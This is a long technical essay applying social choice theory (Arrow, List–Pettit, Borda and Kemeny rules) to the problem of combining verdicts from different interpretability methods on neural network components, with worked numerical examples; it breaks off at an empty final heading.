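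In the opening example, this veto rule returns a three-way tie. People usually see Gibbard's result as bad news for democracy, since a single voter can block any change. A veto is less objectionable in a safety report, where an analyst may want to state only what every method supports. However, each additional method can only remove comparisons from the result.

Okasha (2011) notes in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that impossibility results similar to Arrow's also apply to choosing a winner without ranking the rest, if the choices from different sets of options have to be consistent with one another.

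**Unanimity.** Stegenga accepts that unanimous evidence can mislead. In one example, two doctors each report giving a patient a helpful drug. Each report alone is evidence that the patient will survive, but the two drugs together are lethal. The backup head described earlier is a similar case, since methods that remove one component at a time can all rank it too low.

This weakens the case for unanimity as a guide to the truth, but dropping it adds few useful rules. Robert Wilson proved in 1972 that, if no comparison is fixed in advance, the only new rules are one that always reports a complete tie and those that reverse one method's ballot. A better response to a shared blind spot is to add a method that removes components in pairs.

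**No dictator.** The objection to letting one interpretability method dictate the overall verdict has to be that this wastes evidence, because methods, unlike voters, have no right to a say. Stegenga takes this view, and treats non-dictatorship as a consequence of the principle that scientists should consider all the available evidence.

Yet a rule that considers all the evidence can still always give the same verdict as one method. With the log-odds weights described earlier, a method that is right 90% of the time outweighs two methods combined that are each right 60% of the time, so a panel of those three always returns the first method's verdict. If the methods err independently, this is the best way to use all three, so non-dictatorship is the wrong requirement in such a case.

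Okasha discusses a milder arrangement for choosing between scientific theories, which ranks theories by fit with the data and uses simplicity only to break ties. The equivalent here would be to rely on patching and consult other methods only when patching finds no difference. Okasha objects that the best-fitting theory may be fitting noise in the data. Patching scores from a small set of prompts have the same weakness. The scores are also continuous and almost never tie exactly, so the other methods would hardly ever count.

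An analyst could treat any difference below 0.05 as a tie, but this makes the ballots intransitive. If three heads scored 0.50, 0.46 and 0.42, the first would tie with the second and the second with the third, but the first would beat the third. Exact patching also did worse than a random ranking in the earlier test on a known circuit. Nobody should make a method the dictator before testing it on the kind of model and behaviour in question.

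Stegenga finds **independence** the most troublesome condition and separates two ideas within it. One is that other components should not affect the comparison of A and B. To support this, Stegenga argues that adding a "blue cheese" model of the solar system to a list of astronomical theories should not change the order of the serious ones.

Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, replies that this example tests a different condition. Adding a theory changes the set of options, whereas Arrow's condition keeps the options fixed and changes the ballots. In interpretability, then, a reason to keep a ranking stable when somebody adds a useless component is not necessarily a reason to ignore how the ballots rank other components.

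Lehtinen also gives a positive argument for using that information, taken from the mathematician Donald Saari. A rule that considers each pair separately cannot use the fact that every ballot is a consistent ranking. The opening profile gives majorities of two to one for A over B, B over C and C over A. The same majorities would arise if two incoherent methods each reported that cycle and a third reported its reverse. A rule that treats the methods equally and uses only pairwise counts must give the same result in both cases. Weaker versions of independence, which allow a rule to use more of each ballot, are therefore worth considering.

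Arrow's condition also requires that only rankings count, however much the scores differ. Stegenga defends this by arguing that scientists often cannot say how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, even when they can say which hypothesis it supports more. The people Krishna and colleagues interviewed were in much the same position with scores from different attribution methods.

### Strength and reliability

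Lehtinen thinks restricting evidence to rankings discards too much information. Some social choice theorists reject scores because counting the strength of preferences would favour fanatics over moderates. In science, the equivalent of a fanatic is a method that returns a strong result, perhaps because it is reliable, and counting that strength is not unfair.

Lehtinen illustrates the point with scores that form the same cycle as the opening example. In the table, heads A, B and C replace the original hypotheses x, y and z, and the three methods replace the three kinds of evidence.

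| Head | Attribution | Probing | Circuits | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 0.1, 0.1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.03 |

With equal weights, B wins comfortably because attribution puts it just behind A and probing puts it far ahead of both rivals. Suppose the analyst then learns that the circuit method is very reliable and the other two are not, and therefore weights attribution and probing at 0.1 each and the circuit method at 1. C's total becomes 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 1 × 1 = 1.03, and C wins by a wide margin. B's total is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.19. Lehtinen prints 0.1 for B's total, but this error doesn't affect the order.

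The analyst needs only a rough idea of the weights to choose between these answers. If attribution and probing each have weight w and the circuit method has weight 1, then B's total is 1.9w and C's is 1 + 0.3w. B wins when w is above 0.625, and C wins when it is below. An analyst who is sure that the circuit method deserves at least twice the weight of each of the others can therefore choose C.

Lehtinen argues that choosing which evidence to include already involves a judgement about weights, because the included evidence gets a positive weight and everything else gets zero. Using Borda's rule also involves a judgement about reliability, because it assumes that every method deserves an equal vote. If an analyst knows too little about the methods to weight them even roughly, Lehtinen advises looking for a basis for comparing them instead of combining them.

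This reply refutes the idea that Arrow's theorem makes it impossible to combine evidence. It is less convincing on cycles, which Lehtinen plays down because a researcher can always add or remove a kind of evidence until the cycle goes away. Companies can already hide a biased decision by choosing among explanations, and being able to change the set of methods after seeing their verdicts would give them another way to do it. The analyst should fix the methods and their weights in advance.

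Lehtinen would also prefer people to examine each case rather than apply a mechanical rule. That is good advice for a single important decision, but an automated audit that compares thousands of components across hundreds of behaviours needs some rule, because examining each case is impractical.

### When scores can be compared

Arrow's theorem still applies to scores unless the scores are comparable between voters. Okasha draws this point from Amartya Sen, who extended Arrow's framework from rankings to numbers. Sen asked which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. For example, converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the zero and the unit but not the temperature being described.

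Suppose each method's scores have an arbitrary zero and unit, unrelated to any other method's. A rule that satisfies the version of independence for scores must compare heads A and B using only the two scores each method gives them. But changing the zero and unit can turn any two unequal scores into 1 and 0, so the rule can't distinguish a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1 from a pair scored 0.51 and 0.49. It can use only the order of each method's scores, so Arrow's impossibility result applies again.

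In Lehtinen's table, the winner depends on the units. If the circuit method reported its scores in units half the size, its numbers would double. C's equal-weight total would rise to 2.3, above B's 1.9, and C would win even though nothing about the model had changed.

A shared scale solves the problem, but some weaker forms of comparability are also enough. Okasha cites a result by Tsui and Weymark for scores that are never negative and have a meaningful zero, which makes percentage differences comparable even if each method has its own unit. Multiplying each component's scores works, for example, because changing one method's unit multiplies every component's product by the same number. Okasha uses this result to correct Stegenga's claim that different criteria must share a scale to be compared.

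The sizes of attribution effects may fit this description, because zero means no effect. Signed effects do not fit it, and neither does raw probe accuracy, for which chance is a more natural baseline than zero. Multiplying scores also has a drawback, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. In Lehtinen's table, each head has a score of 0 from one of the methods, so all three products are 0. If 0.05 replaces each zero, the products for A, B and C are 0.005, 0.045 and 0.015, and B wins. Replacing zeros with a different value for each method could change the winner.

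Many common ways of rescaling scores make the numbers look alike without giving them the same meaning. For example, dividing every score by the method's highest score gives each method a top score of 1, even if the method found only noise. It also makes the comparison of two heads depend on a third, because a new highest score shrinks all the others.

A more useful calibration would express every score as a prediction about the same experiment. For instance, each method could predict how much patching a given head will reduce the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". A score of 0.3 would then mean the same thing from every method. Lehtinen gives the example of climate models, whose forecasts of average temperature are easy to compare even when they disagree. Researchers could run the experiment on a sample of heads, fit a conversion from each method's scores to the measured effects,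 and apply that conversion to the remaining heads.

Everyone would still have to agree on the experiment used for calibration. Replacing an activation with zero, with its average, or with its value on another sentence can have different effects, so the calibration would be valid only for the chosen replacement. Calibration also makes little sense for a probe's accuracy, which is not a prediction about what happens when someone changes the model.

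Researchers could turn scores into probabilities by calibrating them on models whose circuits are known. They would record how often each score occurs inside and outside the circuit. Suppose a head's attribution score is four times as common inside the circuit as outside, its probing score 1.5 times as common, and its circuit score half as common. If the methods' errors are independent, these ratios multiply the odds that the head belongs to the circuit by 4 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 3. Initial odds of 1 to 20 become 3 to 20, a probability of about 13%.

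This procedure resembles Okasha's example of Bayesian reasoning, which ranks theories by multiplying each theory's initial probability by the probability of the evidence given that theory. Okasha shows that the Bayesian rule satisfies the score versions of unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship, which is possible because probabilities carry much more information than rankings. The calibration would also handle a method that does worse than chance, since high scores from it would lower the odds.

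The main difficulty is that researchers know the circuits of only a few small, artificial networks, and a conversion that works on those may fail on a large language model. Closely related methods also make the same errors, so multiplying their results as if they were independent would count the same evidence twice.

Even good calibration would not identify one correct rule. Okasha points out that comparable scores replace Arrow's problem with one that the philosopher Thomas Kuhn raised about scientific theories, which is that many reasonable rules can give different answers. With comparable scores, ranking heads by a weighted sum of their scores and ranking them by their lowest score both satisfy Arrow's conditions, but a very high score from one method can offset low scores from the others only under the sum.

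### Disagreement between retrained models

A different impossibility result concerns one attribution method applied to many models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider retraining the same kind of model with different random seeds. In their example, a credit model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. The model can rely on either feature, so SHAP may rank income as more important in about half of 20 training runs.

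They define three properties of a feature ranking.

- It is *faithful* to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the attribution method gives j a higher score in that model.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every retrained model.
- It is *complete* if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two retrained models score a pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose one model scores income above debt-to-income ratio and the other does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say income, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both models. The ranking is then unfaithful to the model that scores debt-to-income ratio higher.

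The paper compares its result with Arrow's theorem and concludes, after a search, that no interesting theorem covers both. In Arrow's setting, a rule takes all the ballots together and may return a different ranking for each profile. The paper's result instead concerns a single fixed ranking that must match every model separately, which is plainly impossible as soon as two models disagree. Arrow's theorem is harder to prove because it requires much less of the combined ranking, which may overrule any voter on some pairs. The paper's result therefore has no bearing on whether attribution, probing and circuit methods can produce a good joint ranking for one model.

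How much this result matters in practice depends on how often retraining reverses a ranking. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Correlation between features (collinearity) is not enough to cause this instability by itself, although the paper's subtitle names it as the cause. In simulations, the order of two correlated features flipped between about 44% and 53% of the time when they played equal roles, but never when their roles were unequal, even at a correlation of 0.95.

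The proposed remedy, DASH, gives up completeness. It trains M models with different seeds and averages the size of each feature's SHAP values across them. Features that play equal roles have the same average as M grows, so DASH reports them as tied. With a limited number of models, the averages will rarely be exactly equal, so the analyst needs a test. The test divides each pair's average difference in importance by its standard error and treats the pair as unresolved if the result lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

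The number of models needed depends on how close the two features are. To get the order wrong no more than 5% of the time, the analyst needs about

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models, where Δ is the true difference in average importance and σ is the standard deviation of that difference between models. When Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. When Δ is 0.15 of σ, it takes about 120. If Δ is zero, no number will do, and a tie is the right answer.

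In simulations, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate for correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%. Resampling data from a single model did not reduce it, because the disagreement comes from training rather than from errors in estimating SHAP values. The paper's summary gives a flip rate below 1% for 25 or more models, which is too optimistic. For the least stable pair in a breast cancer dataset, the rate was still 29.8% with 25 models.

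The average shows which features models trained in this way tend to use. Somebody investigating a deployed model needs to know which features that model uses, and the average may hide this. If the deployed credit model relies on income, a tie between income and debt-to-income ratio is a poor explanation of its decisions. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend also reporting that model's own SHAP values, with a warning about their instability.

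Averaging over retrained models is also hard to extend to circuits. Income is the same feature in every credit model, but the attention head that performs a given function in one language model may have no counterpart in the same position in another. Training a large language model 25 times would also be far too expensive for most purposes.

Reporting ties is easier to adapt to rival methods. In the opening cycle, renaming A as B, B as C and C as A only changes which method cast which ballot. Any rule that returns a ranking and treats all methods alike and all heads alike must therefore rank the three heads equally. The tie means that the ballots balance out. It is not evidence that the heads matter equally, so the analyst should publish the three ballots alongside it.

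## Combining yes-or-no verdicts on connected claims

Safety reports often require a verdict rather than a ranking. Suppose a language model refuses dangerous requests, and three analysts want to know whether the refusals are due to one site in the network, such as a layer's activations at the end of the prompt. Each analyst judges three claims.

- *p*: the information that the request is dangerous is present at the site.
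- *q*: changing the site changes whether the model refuses.
- *r*: the site drives refusals through that information.

They agree to accept r exactly when they accept both p and q.

| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Analyst 2 | yes | no | no |
| Analyst 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each analyst is consistent, but the majority accepts p and q and rejects r, even though p and q together imply r. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found the same problem in courts. A defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A majority of judges can accept each point while a majority also finds the defendant not liable.

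### The List–Pettit theorem

List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They require an aggregation rule to meet three conditions.

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every combination of verdicts, as long as each analyst's own verdicts are rational.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if the analysts swap their sets of verdicts.
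- *Systematicity*: the group's verdict on a claim depends only on the analysts' verdicts on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

A rational set of verdicts is complete (it accepts each claim or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from the claims it accepts). The theorem shows that if two or more analysts judge at least p, q, "p and q", and the negation of "p and q", no rule that meets the three conditions always gives the group a rational set of verdicts.

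The main case of the proof uses the table above, where two analysts accept p, two accept q and two accept not-r. Anonymity and systematicity therefore require the group to accept all three claims or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because p and q entail r. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept r, which entails p, a claim it has not accepted. The proof extends to any larger odd number of analysts by adding pairs in which one analyst accepts p, q and r and the other rejects all three. For an even number, the verdicts can be arranged so that r and not-r have equal support, and the group must then accept both or neither.

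Arrow's theorem is about rankings, but a ranking is also a set of connected yes-or-no verdicts. In the cycle from the previous section, the three claims are "A is above B", "B is above C" and "A is above C". The attribution ballot becomes yes-yes-yes, the circuit ballot yes-no-no and the probing ballot no-yes-no, which gives the same table as before. List and Pettit (2004), in a companion paper also titled *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, translate rankings into verdicts this way but find no obvious way to do the reverse. An analyst's verdicts show which complete set of verdicts the analyst prefers, but not how they would rank the other sets.

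List and Pettit conclude that neither their theorem nor Arrow's is a simple corollary of the other. Their theorem assumes anonymity, which is stronger than Arrow's ban on dictators, and systematicity, which is stronger than Arrow's independence because independence allows a different rule for each pair of alternatives. But their theorem doesn't need Arrow's unanimity condition.

Dietrich and List (2006), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, came closer to a common result. They kept independence and unanimity but dropped the requirement that the same rule decide every claim. They proved that only dictatorships satisfy both conditions if the claims are connected tightly enough. Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties follows as a special case.

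The claims p, q and r are not connected that tightly. Suppose the group accepts a claim if every analyst accepts it, and rejects it otherwise. All the analysts accept r exactly when all of them accept both p and q, so the result is always consistent, and no analyst is a dictator. This rule violates only systematicity, because the group accepts p only if every analyst does but accepts not-p if even one does. In the example, the group would reject p although two of the three analysts found the information at the site.

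A safer version leaves a claim open unless all the analysts agree on it. This satisfies all three of List and Pettit's conditions but gives up completeness, and in the example it returns no verdict. With three claims, the group can relax full agreement without contradicting itself if it adopts only verdicts that more than two-thirds of the analysts support, such as seven out of ten. Fewer than a third then dissent from each verdict, so if the group adopted p, q and not-r, at least one analyst would have to hold all three, which no consistent analyst does.

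Majority voting is also safe for an odd number of analysts who can line up so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. Analysts who run the same tests and differ only in how large an effect they require would form such a line, from the most lenient to the strictest. The majority verdict then always matches that of the analyst in the middle. The three analysts in the example cannot form such a line, because anyone who disagrees with both of the others on a claim must stand at an end, and all three do so on some claim. Analyst 1 alone accepts r, and each of the others alone rejects a claim that the other two accept.

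### Voting on the premises or the conclusion

The group can avoid the contradiction by treating some claims as premises and others as conclusions. If it votes on the premises p and q and derives the conclusion r, it accepts r. If it votes only on r, it rejects r and reaches no verdict on p or q, so a reader can't tell whether the information is missing or the model doesn't use it.

Which procedure is more accurate depends on whether r is true. Suppose each analyst judges p and q independently, is right about each 80% of the time, and derives r from those judgments. If p and q are both true, voting on the premises gets r right 80% of the time, and voting on the conclusion 70%. If p is true and q is false, the figures are 91% for the premises and 93% for the conclusion. Voting on the premises therefore finds more real mechanisms but also reports slightly more false ones.

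Voting on the premises can also overrule a unanimous group. In an example from List and Pettit, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each doubts a different premise, so all three oppose the plan. But every premise has a two-to-one majority, so voting on the premises approves the plan.

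List warns in *Group knowledge and group rationality* that the result also depends on which claims count as premises. In the refusal example, a group that votes on p and r accepts p and rejects r, so it must reject q. A group that votes on q and r must instead reject p. Someone who wants a particular answer can therefore get it by choosing the premises after seeing the verdicts.

### Letting each method decide what it can test

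Under both procedures, every analyst votes on each claim the group puts to a vote. This makes little sense if Analyst 2 has only trained a probe and Analyst 3 has only run an ablation (an experiment that removes or overwrites part of the network). List describes a *distributed* procedure in which specialists vote only on the premises they know about. Here, Analyst 2 would decide p based on the probe, Analyst 3 would decide q based on the ablation, and r would follow from their two verdicts.

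Dietrich (2015), in *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others*, generalizes this approach. One claim is relevant to another if people's verdicts on the first should affect the group's verdict on the second. Dietrich replaces the usual independence condition with a weaker one, under which the group's verdict on a claim may depend only on people's verdicts on the claims relevant to it. In the example, each of p and q is relevant to itself and to r.

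The group then works through the claims in order of priority, starting with those that depend on no others. It can decide each of these by a different method, such as a vote among experts. If the earlier decisions settle a later claim, the group derives it from them, and otherwise it votes. Dietrich proves that this procedure respects relevance and never produces a contradiction if relevance carries over from one step to the next and claims on separate branches don't constrain each other logically. The example meets both conditions, because overwriting a whole site can change the output whether or not the site contains the information in question.

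The drawback is that the group may have to ignore agreement about the conclusion. Without Analyst 1, if Analyst 2's probe decides p and Analyst 3's ablation decides q, the group accepts both premises and therefore r, although both analysts reject r. Dietrich calls this kind of agreement spurious because the analysts reject r for different reasons. The conclusion r can be false in three ways (only p is false, only q is false, or both are) but true in only one, so Dietrich requires the group to respect unanimous acceptance of r but not unanimous rejection.

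This is reasonable if Analyst 2 was only guessing about q. If Analyst 2 had run a second ablation and found no effect, the procedure would discard real evidence. Relying on one test per claim also means that no other test can catch its errors. If the probe is right 90% of the time and the ablation 80%, and their errors are independent, both are right only 72% of the time. Replacing the single ablation with a majority vote among three independent ones would raise this to 81%.

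The impossibility can persist under the weaker condition based on relevance. Dietrich proves four further impossibility theorems under that condition, one of which includes Arrow's theorem as a special case. If the claims are comparisons such as "head A matters more than head B", the analysts still face Arrow's impossibility result.

### When separating the claims removes the conflict

In the final layers of Huang and Chang's counting network, probes succeeded but patching had no effect. These results conflict only if both are votes on r. As verdicts on p and q they are compatible, and together they suggest that the answer no longer depends on that copy of the count. In the middle layers, probes failed but patching had an effect. The patch there may have encoded that it contained a shape, which the network would need for counting, rather than the total.

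Some conflicts disappear because a "no" only means that a test found nothing. Barez and colleagues warn against treating low probe accuracy as proof that information is absent, and an ablation without an effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the information. If Analyst 2's "no" to q and Analyst 3's "no" to p only mean that their tests found nothing, they should count as blanks. That leaves a "yes" to p and a "yes" to q, which don't conflict.

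However, those two verdicts do not establish r. The site might also record the language of the request, and overwriting the site might change the output only because it erases that record. In that case, the rule that r follows from p and q is wrong, and no voting procedure can correct it. The analysts need a stronger version of q, which says that removing this particular information changes the output.

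Amnesic probing tests the stronger claim. If h is the site's activation and w is the direction that the probe reads, it replaces h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

which leaves no component along w. A related test copies only that component from one input to another. If h₁ comes from a dangerous request and h₂ from a harmless one, the patched activation is

h₂ + ((h₁ − h₂)·w / ‖w‖²) w.

Removal tests whether the behaviour depends on the information at this site, while copying tests whether that information is enough to change the behaviour. Copying may have an effect even though removal has none, for example because the information is also stored elsewhere in the model, so these results can also both be correct.

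The stronger q entails p, because removing information can change the output only if the information was there. Verdicts can therefore conflict in a way they couldn't under the original q. If one team's probe finds nothing and another team reports that removing the information changes the model's refusals, at least one of them is wrong about the site. The probe may be too simple, or the removal may have damaged something else, which Barez and colleagues list as a common weakness of such methods. The second team can check for such damage by removing random directions of the same size. If two teams get different results from the same intervention, inputs and output measure, separating the claims can't help, and they have to repeat the experiment or weigh one result against the other.

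### Circuits that feed a probe

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* applies this kind of separation to real language models by building one graph for a probe and another for the model's output. The researchers replaced part of each layer with a stand-in built from sparse features, then traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which to the next word's score. The graphs can differ because a model can recognise a concept without expressing it. For instance, given a harassment report that quotes an insult, the model may continue with the harmless word "removed".

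The table shows what happened in Gemma-2-2B when they disabled the features in only one graph or in both.

| Features disabled | Toxicity: probe score | Toxicity: next word changed | Truthfulness: probe score | Truthfulness: next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Probe graph only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Output graph only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

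The toxicity results give a real example of p without q. Disabling the probe-only features removed 60% of the probe's score but never changed the next word, so a probe and an ablation could give opposite verdicts about these features and both be right. The researchers chose the features for their estimated influence on one target and not the other, which explains part of the separation. The results also don't reproduce the voting paradox, because the "yes-no" and "no-yes" patterns belong to different sets of features, whereas the three analysts disagreed about a single site.

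The paper's conclusion that a model uses separate circuits to recognize a concept and to choose its words is too strong. For both concepts, disabling the shared features lowered the probe's score more than disabling the probe-only features did. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, disabling the probe-only features for truthfulness barely changed the probe's score.

The shared features are the hardest case for the rule that r follows from p and q. Disabling them lowered the toxicity score and changed the next word in 38% of cases, so both premises hold. But a feature that responds to insults could affect the next word through grammar or topic as well as through toxicity. A more direct test of r would be to copy only the component along the toxicity probe's direction from a toxic sentence to a harmless one.

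## Kemeny's rule compared with Borda and other positional rules

Auditors who have to pick a few attention heads for closer study need a ranking, and separate verdicts on separate claims don't provide one. Borda's rule and Kemeny's rule are the best-supported ways to produce a ranking, but they can give different rankings from the same ballots. In the five ballots used earlier, three methods rank A B C and two rank B C A. Borda's rule returns B A C for these ballots, and Kemeny's returns A B C.

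### Why the results differ

A ranks one place above B on three of the ballots and two places below it on the other two. Borda's rule counts places, so A gains three points on B, loses four, and finishes one point behind. Kemeny's rule counts only which of the two is higher on each ballot, so A leads by three ballots to two.

Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, puts both rules in one family. Suppose a ballot has x in place i and y further down in place j. Under Kemeny's rule, the ballot gives 1 point to every ranking that places x above y, regardless of the gap between them on the ballot. Under Borda's rule, it gives j − i points. Each rule picks the ranking with the most points. Lederer's seven-ballot example shows how much the two chosen rankings can differ.

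| Number of ballots | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | B | A | D |
| 2 | B | A | D | C |
| 2 | A | D | C | B |

Borda's rule gives A 13 points, B 12, C 11 and D 6, so its ranking is A, B, C, D. Kemeny's rule returns C, B, A, D, which reverses the top three.

Whether a wide gap in rank should count for more depends on what it reflects. A method that ranks one head 300 places above another has probably measured a real difference, whereas two neighbours could easily swap places if someone reran the method. But the gap only counts the heads in between. If a method scores most heads near zero, heads hundreds of places apart in the middle of its ballot may have almost the same score, while the top two may have very different scores. Borda's equal steps suit such scores badly. Reciprocal rank fusion has larger steps near the top. With k = 60, moving from second place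 to first adds about as much to a head's score as moving from 500th to 428th.

No choice of points makes a positional rule always follow the majority. Young repeats an example of Condorcet's with 81 voters, in which candidate A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21. A has 31 first places and 39 second places, B has 39 first places and 31 second places, and each comes last 11 times. Any rule that gives more points for first place than for second therefore puts B ahead of A.

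Borda's rule never ranks first a component that loses to every other component by a majority. *Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) credits Okamoto and Sakai with showing that it is the only positional rule with this guarantee. Plurality, which counts only first places, can rank such a component first. In an example from Borda that Young also discusses, the candidate with the most first places, 8 out of 21, loses to each of the other two by 13 to 8.

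### The axioms behind each rule

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets every desirable condition, so theorists often defend a rule by showing that it alone meets a certain list of reasonable conditions. Young did this in 1974 for Borda's rule as a way of choosing winners, and Nitzan and Rubinstein extended the result to full rankings in 1981. Goto and Nakada list the four conditions that Nitzan and Rubinstein used.

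- *Neutrality*: renaming the components changes nothing except the names in the result.
- *Consistency*: if two separate sets of ballots each lead to x ranking at least as high as y, so do the two sets together. If x is strictly higher in either result, it is strictly higher in the combined one.
- *Faithfulness*: with a single ballot, the result is that ballot.
- *Cancellation*: if every pair of components ties in a majority vote, the result is a complete tie.

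Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, did the same for Kemeny's rule. Their theorem has three conditions. Neutrality is the same as above, but the other two concern whole rankings and allow a rule to return several tied rankings. Zwicker (2004) restates the theorem concisely in *Note on an Extension of a Theorem of Saari and Merlin*.

- *Consistency*: if two separate sets of ballots have at least one winning ranking in common, the winning rankings for all the ballots together are exactly the ones they share.
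- *The Condorcet condition*: if a majority ranks x above y, no winning ranking puts y directly above x. If x and y tie, swapping them wherever they are neighbours turns one winning ranking into another.

The Condorcet condition covers only neighbours in the ranking because no ranking can respect every majority in a cycle. If majorities rank A above B, B above C and C above A, the ranking A B C respects the majorities between neighbours and overrules only the one between A and C.

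Kemeny's rule and Borda's rule both violate Arrow's independence condition. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin argues for a weaker version of the condition that Borda's rule meets. Young argues for a different weaker version that Kemeny's rule meets.

The two consistency conditions have different practical consequences. Suppose two teams each run many methods on the same three heads and apply Kemeny's rule.

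| Ballots | Kemeny's ranking |
|---|---|
| Team 1: five A B C, four B C A, four C A B | A B C |
| Team 2: four A C B, three C A B | A C B |
| All 20 ballots | C A B |

Both teams conclude that A is the most important head, but pooling their ballots puts C first, because C then beats each of the others 11 to 9. This doesn't violate Young and Levenglick's version of consistency, because the condition applies only when the teams share a full ranking, and theirs differ. Borda's rule puts A first for both teams and for the pool.

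Young and Levenglick prove that, with three or more candidates, no rule that only chooses winners can be consistent and also choose the majority winner whenever there is one. If a rule picked B or C from Team 1's cycle instead of A, a different second team could produce the same conflict.

An analyst who reports only the top head has some reason to prefer Borda's version of consistency, because it would be awkward to explain why combining two teams' data changed a result they agreed on. But the axioms don't establish how often a rule is right, which matters more when the ballots are estimates of a fact.

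### Kemeny's ranking as an estimate

The usual argument for Kemeny's accuracy relies on the Mallows model, a noise model in which a ballot is less probable the more it disagrees with the true ranking. To produce a ballot, a voter compares every pair of components and gets each comparison right with probability p, which is above one half. If the answers form a cycle, the voter starts again (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015, *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*).

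With m components there are M = m(m − 1)/2 pairs. A ballot that disagrees with the true ranking on d of them has M − d correct comparisons and d wrong ones, so its probability is proportional to

p^(M − d) × (1 − p)^d.

Dividing by p^M, which is the same for every ballot, leaves φ^d, where φ = (1 − p)/p. If the ballots are independent, their joint probability is proportional to the product

φ^(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

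Since φ is less than 1, this is largest for the ranking with the fewest total disagreements, which is Kemeny's ranking.

For the five ballots, suppose that p = 0.6, so φ = 2/3, and that all six rankings are equally likely before anyone sees the ballots.

| True ranking | Total disagreements | Probability given the ballots |
|---|---|---|
| A B C | 4 | 41.9% |
| B A C | 5 | 27.9% |
| B C A | 6 | 18.6% |
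| A C B | 9 | 5.5% |
| C A B | 10 | 3.7% |
| C B A | 11 | 2.4% |

Kemeny's ranking is the most probable, but it is still more likely to be wrong than right. A's lead over B is also much smaller than it first appears from the table. The rankings that put A first have a combined probability of 47.4%, and those that put B first have 46.5%. If p falls to 0.55, A B C is still the most probable ranking, but B is more likely than A to be the most important component, by 44% to 40%.

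Young made this point in general form in a 1988 paper, *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*. When p is just above one half, the Borda winner is the component most likely to be the best. In that case φ = 1 − δ for a very small δ, so φ^d is approximately 1 − δd. The probability that x is best is proportional to the sum of these terms over every ranking with x first. Comparisons between the other components make no difference to that sum, because each order of any two appears in half of the rankings. The sum therefore depends only on how often x beats the others on the ballots, which is its Borda score.

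Which rule to use therefore depends partly on the question. Kemeny's rule gives the most probable complete ranking under this model, but finding the head most likely to be the most important requires adding up, for each head, the probabilities of all the rankings that put it first. When the methods are only slightly better than chance, Borda's rule approximates that calculation.

### Distance and averaging

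Kemeny's rule also makes sense without a noise model, because it chooses the ranking closest to the ballots. Bhatt and colleagues treat the mean, the median and Kemeny's rule as minimising the total distance to the methods' reports, each with its own measure of distance.

Borda's rule fits the same pattern, because ordering components by average place minimises the sum of squared differences in place between the result and the ballots. For the five ballots, this sum is 10 for B A C and 12 for A B C. B A C disagrees with more of the individual comparisons, but its sum is smaller because A B C puts A first when two ballots put it last, a difference of two places that counts as four when squared.

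Squaring each ballot's number of disagreements before summing gives unusual ballots more influence than they have under Kemeny's rule. Young illustrates this with 41 voters, of whom 21 rank a b c, 5 rank b c a, 4 rank c a b and 11 rank c b a. Kemeny's rule returns a b c, the ranking chosen by more than half the voters. Minimising the sum of squares returns b a c, because each of the 11 voters with the reverse order adds 3² = 9 to the total for a b c. An interpretability method that produces a nearly reversed ballot through a sign error would have the same outsized influence.

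Kemeny's rule can also be described using a mean, so describing it only as a median is misleading. Zwicker plots each ballot as a point with one coordinate for every pair of components and takes the mean of the points. Each coordinate is +1 if the ballot ranks the pair in one order and −1 if it ranks them in the other. Kemeny's result is the ranking whose point is nearest to that mean. With coordinates for "A above B", "B above C" and "A above C", the mean of the five ballots is (0.2, 1, 0.2), and the nearest ranking is A B C at (1, 1, 1). Borda's rule averages places instead, which gives 1.8 for A, 1.6 for B and 2.6 for C.

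Bhatt and colleagues also prove that the error of the mean explanation is never greater than the average error of the individual methods. They conclude that combining explanations does better than using one alone, which is too strong. Suppose a head's true score is 0.5 and three methods report 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The mean is about 0.77, so its error is about 0.27, which equals the methods' average error, while the first method has no error. The result is still useful to an analyst who doesn't know which method is best, because the mean's error is no greater than the expected error of a method chosen at random.

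### Computing Kemeny's ranking

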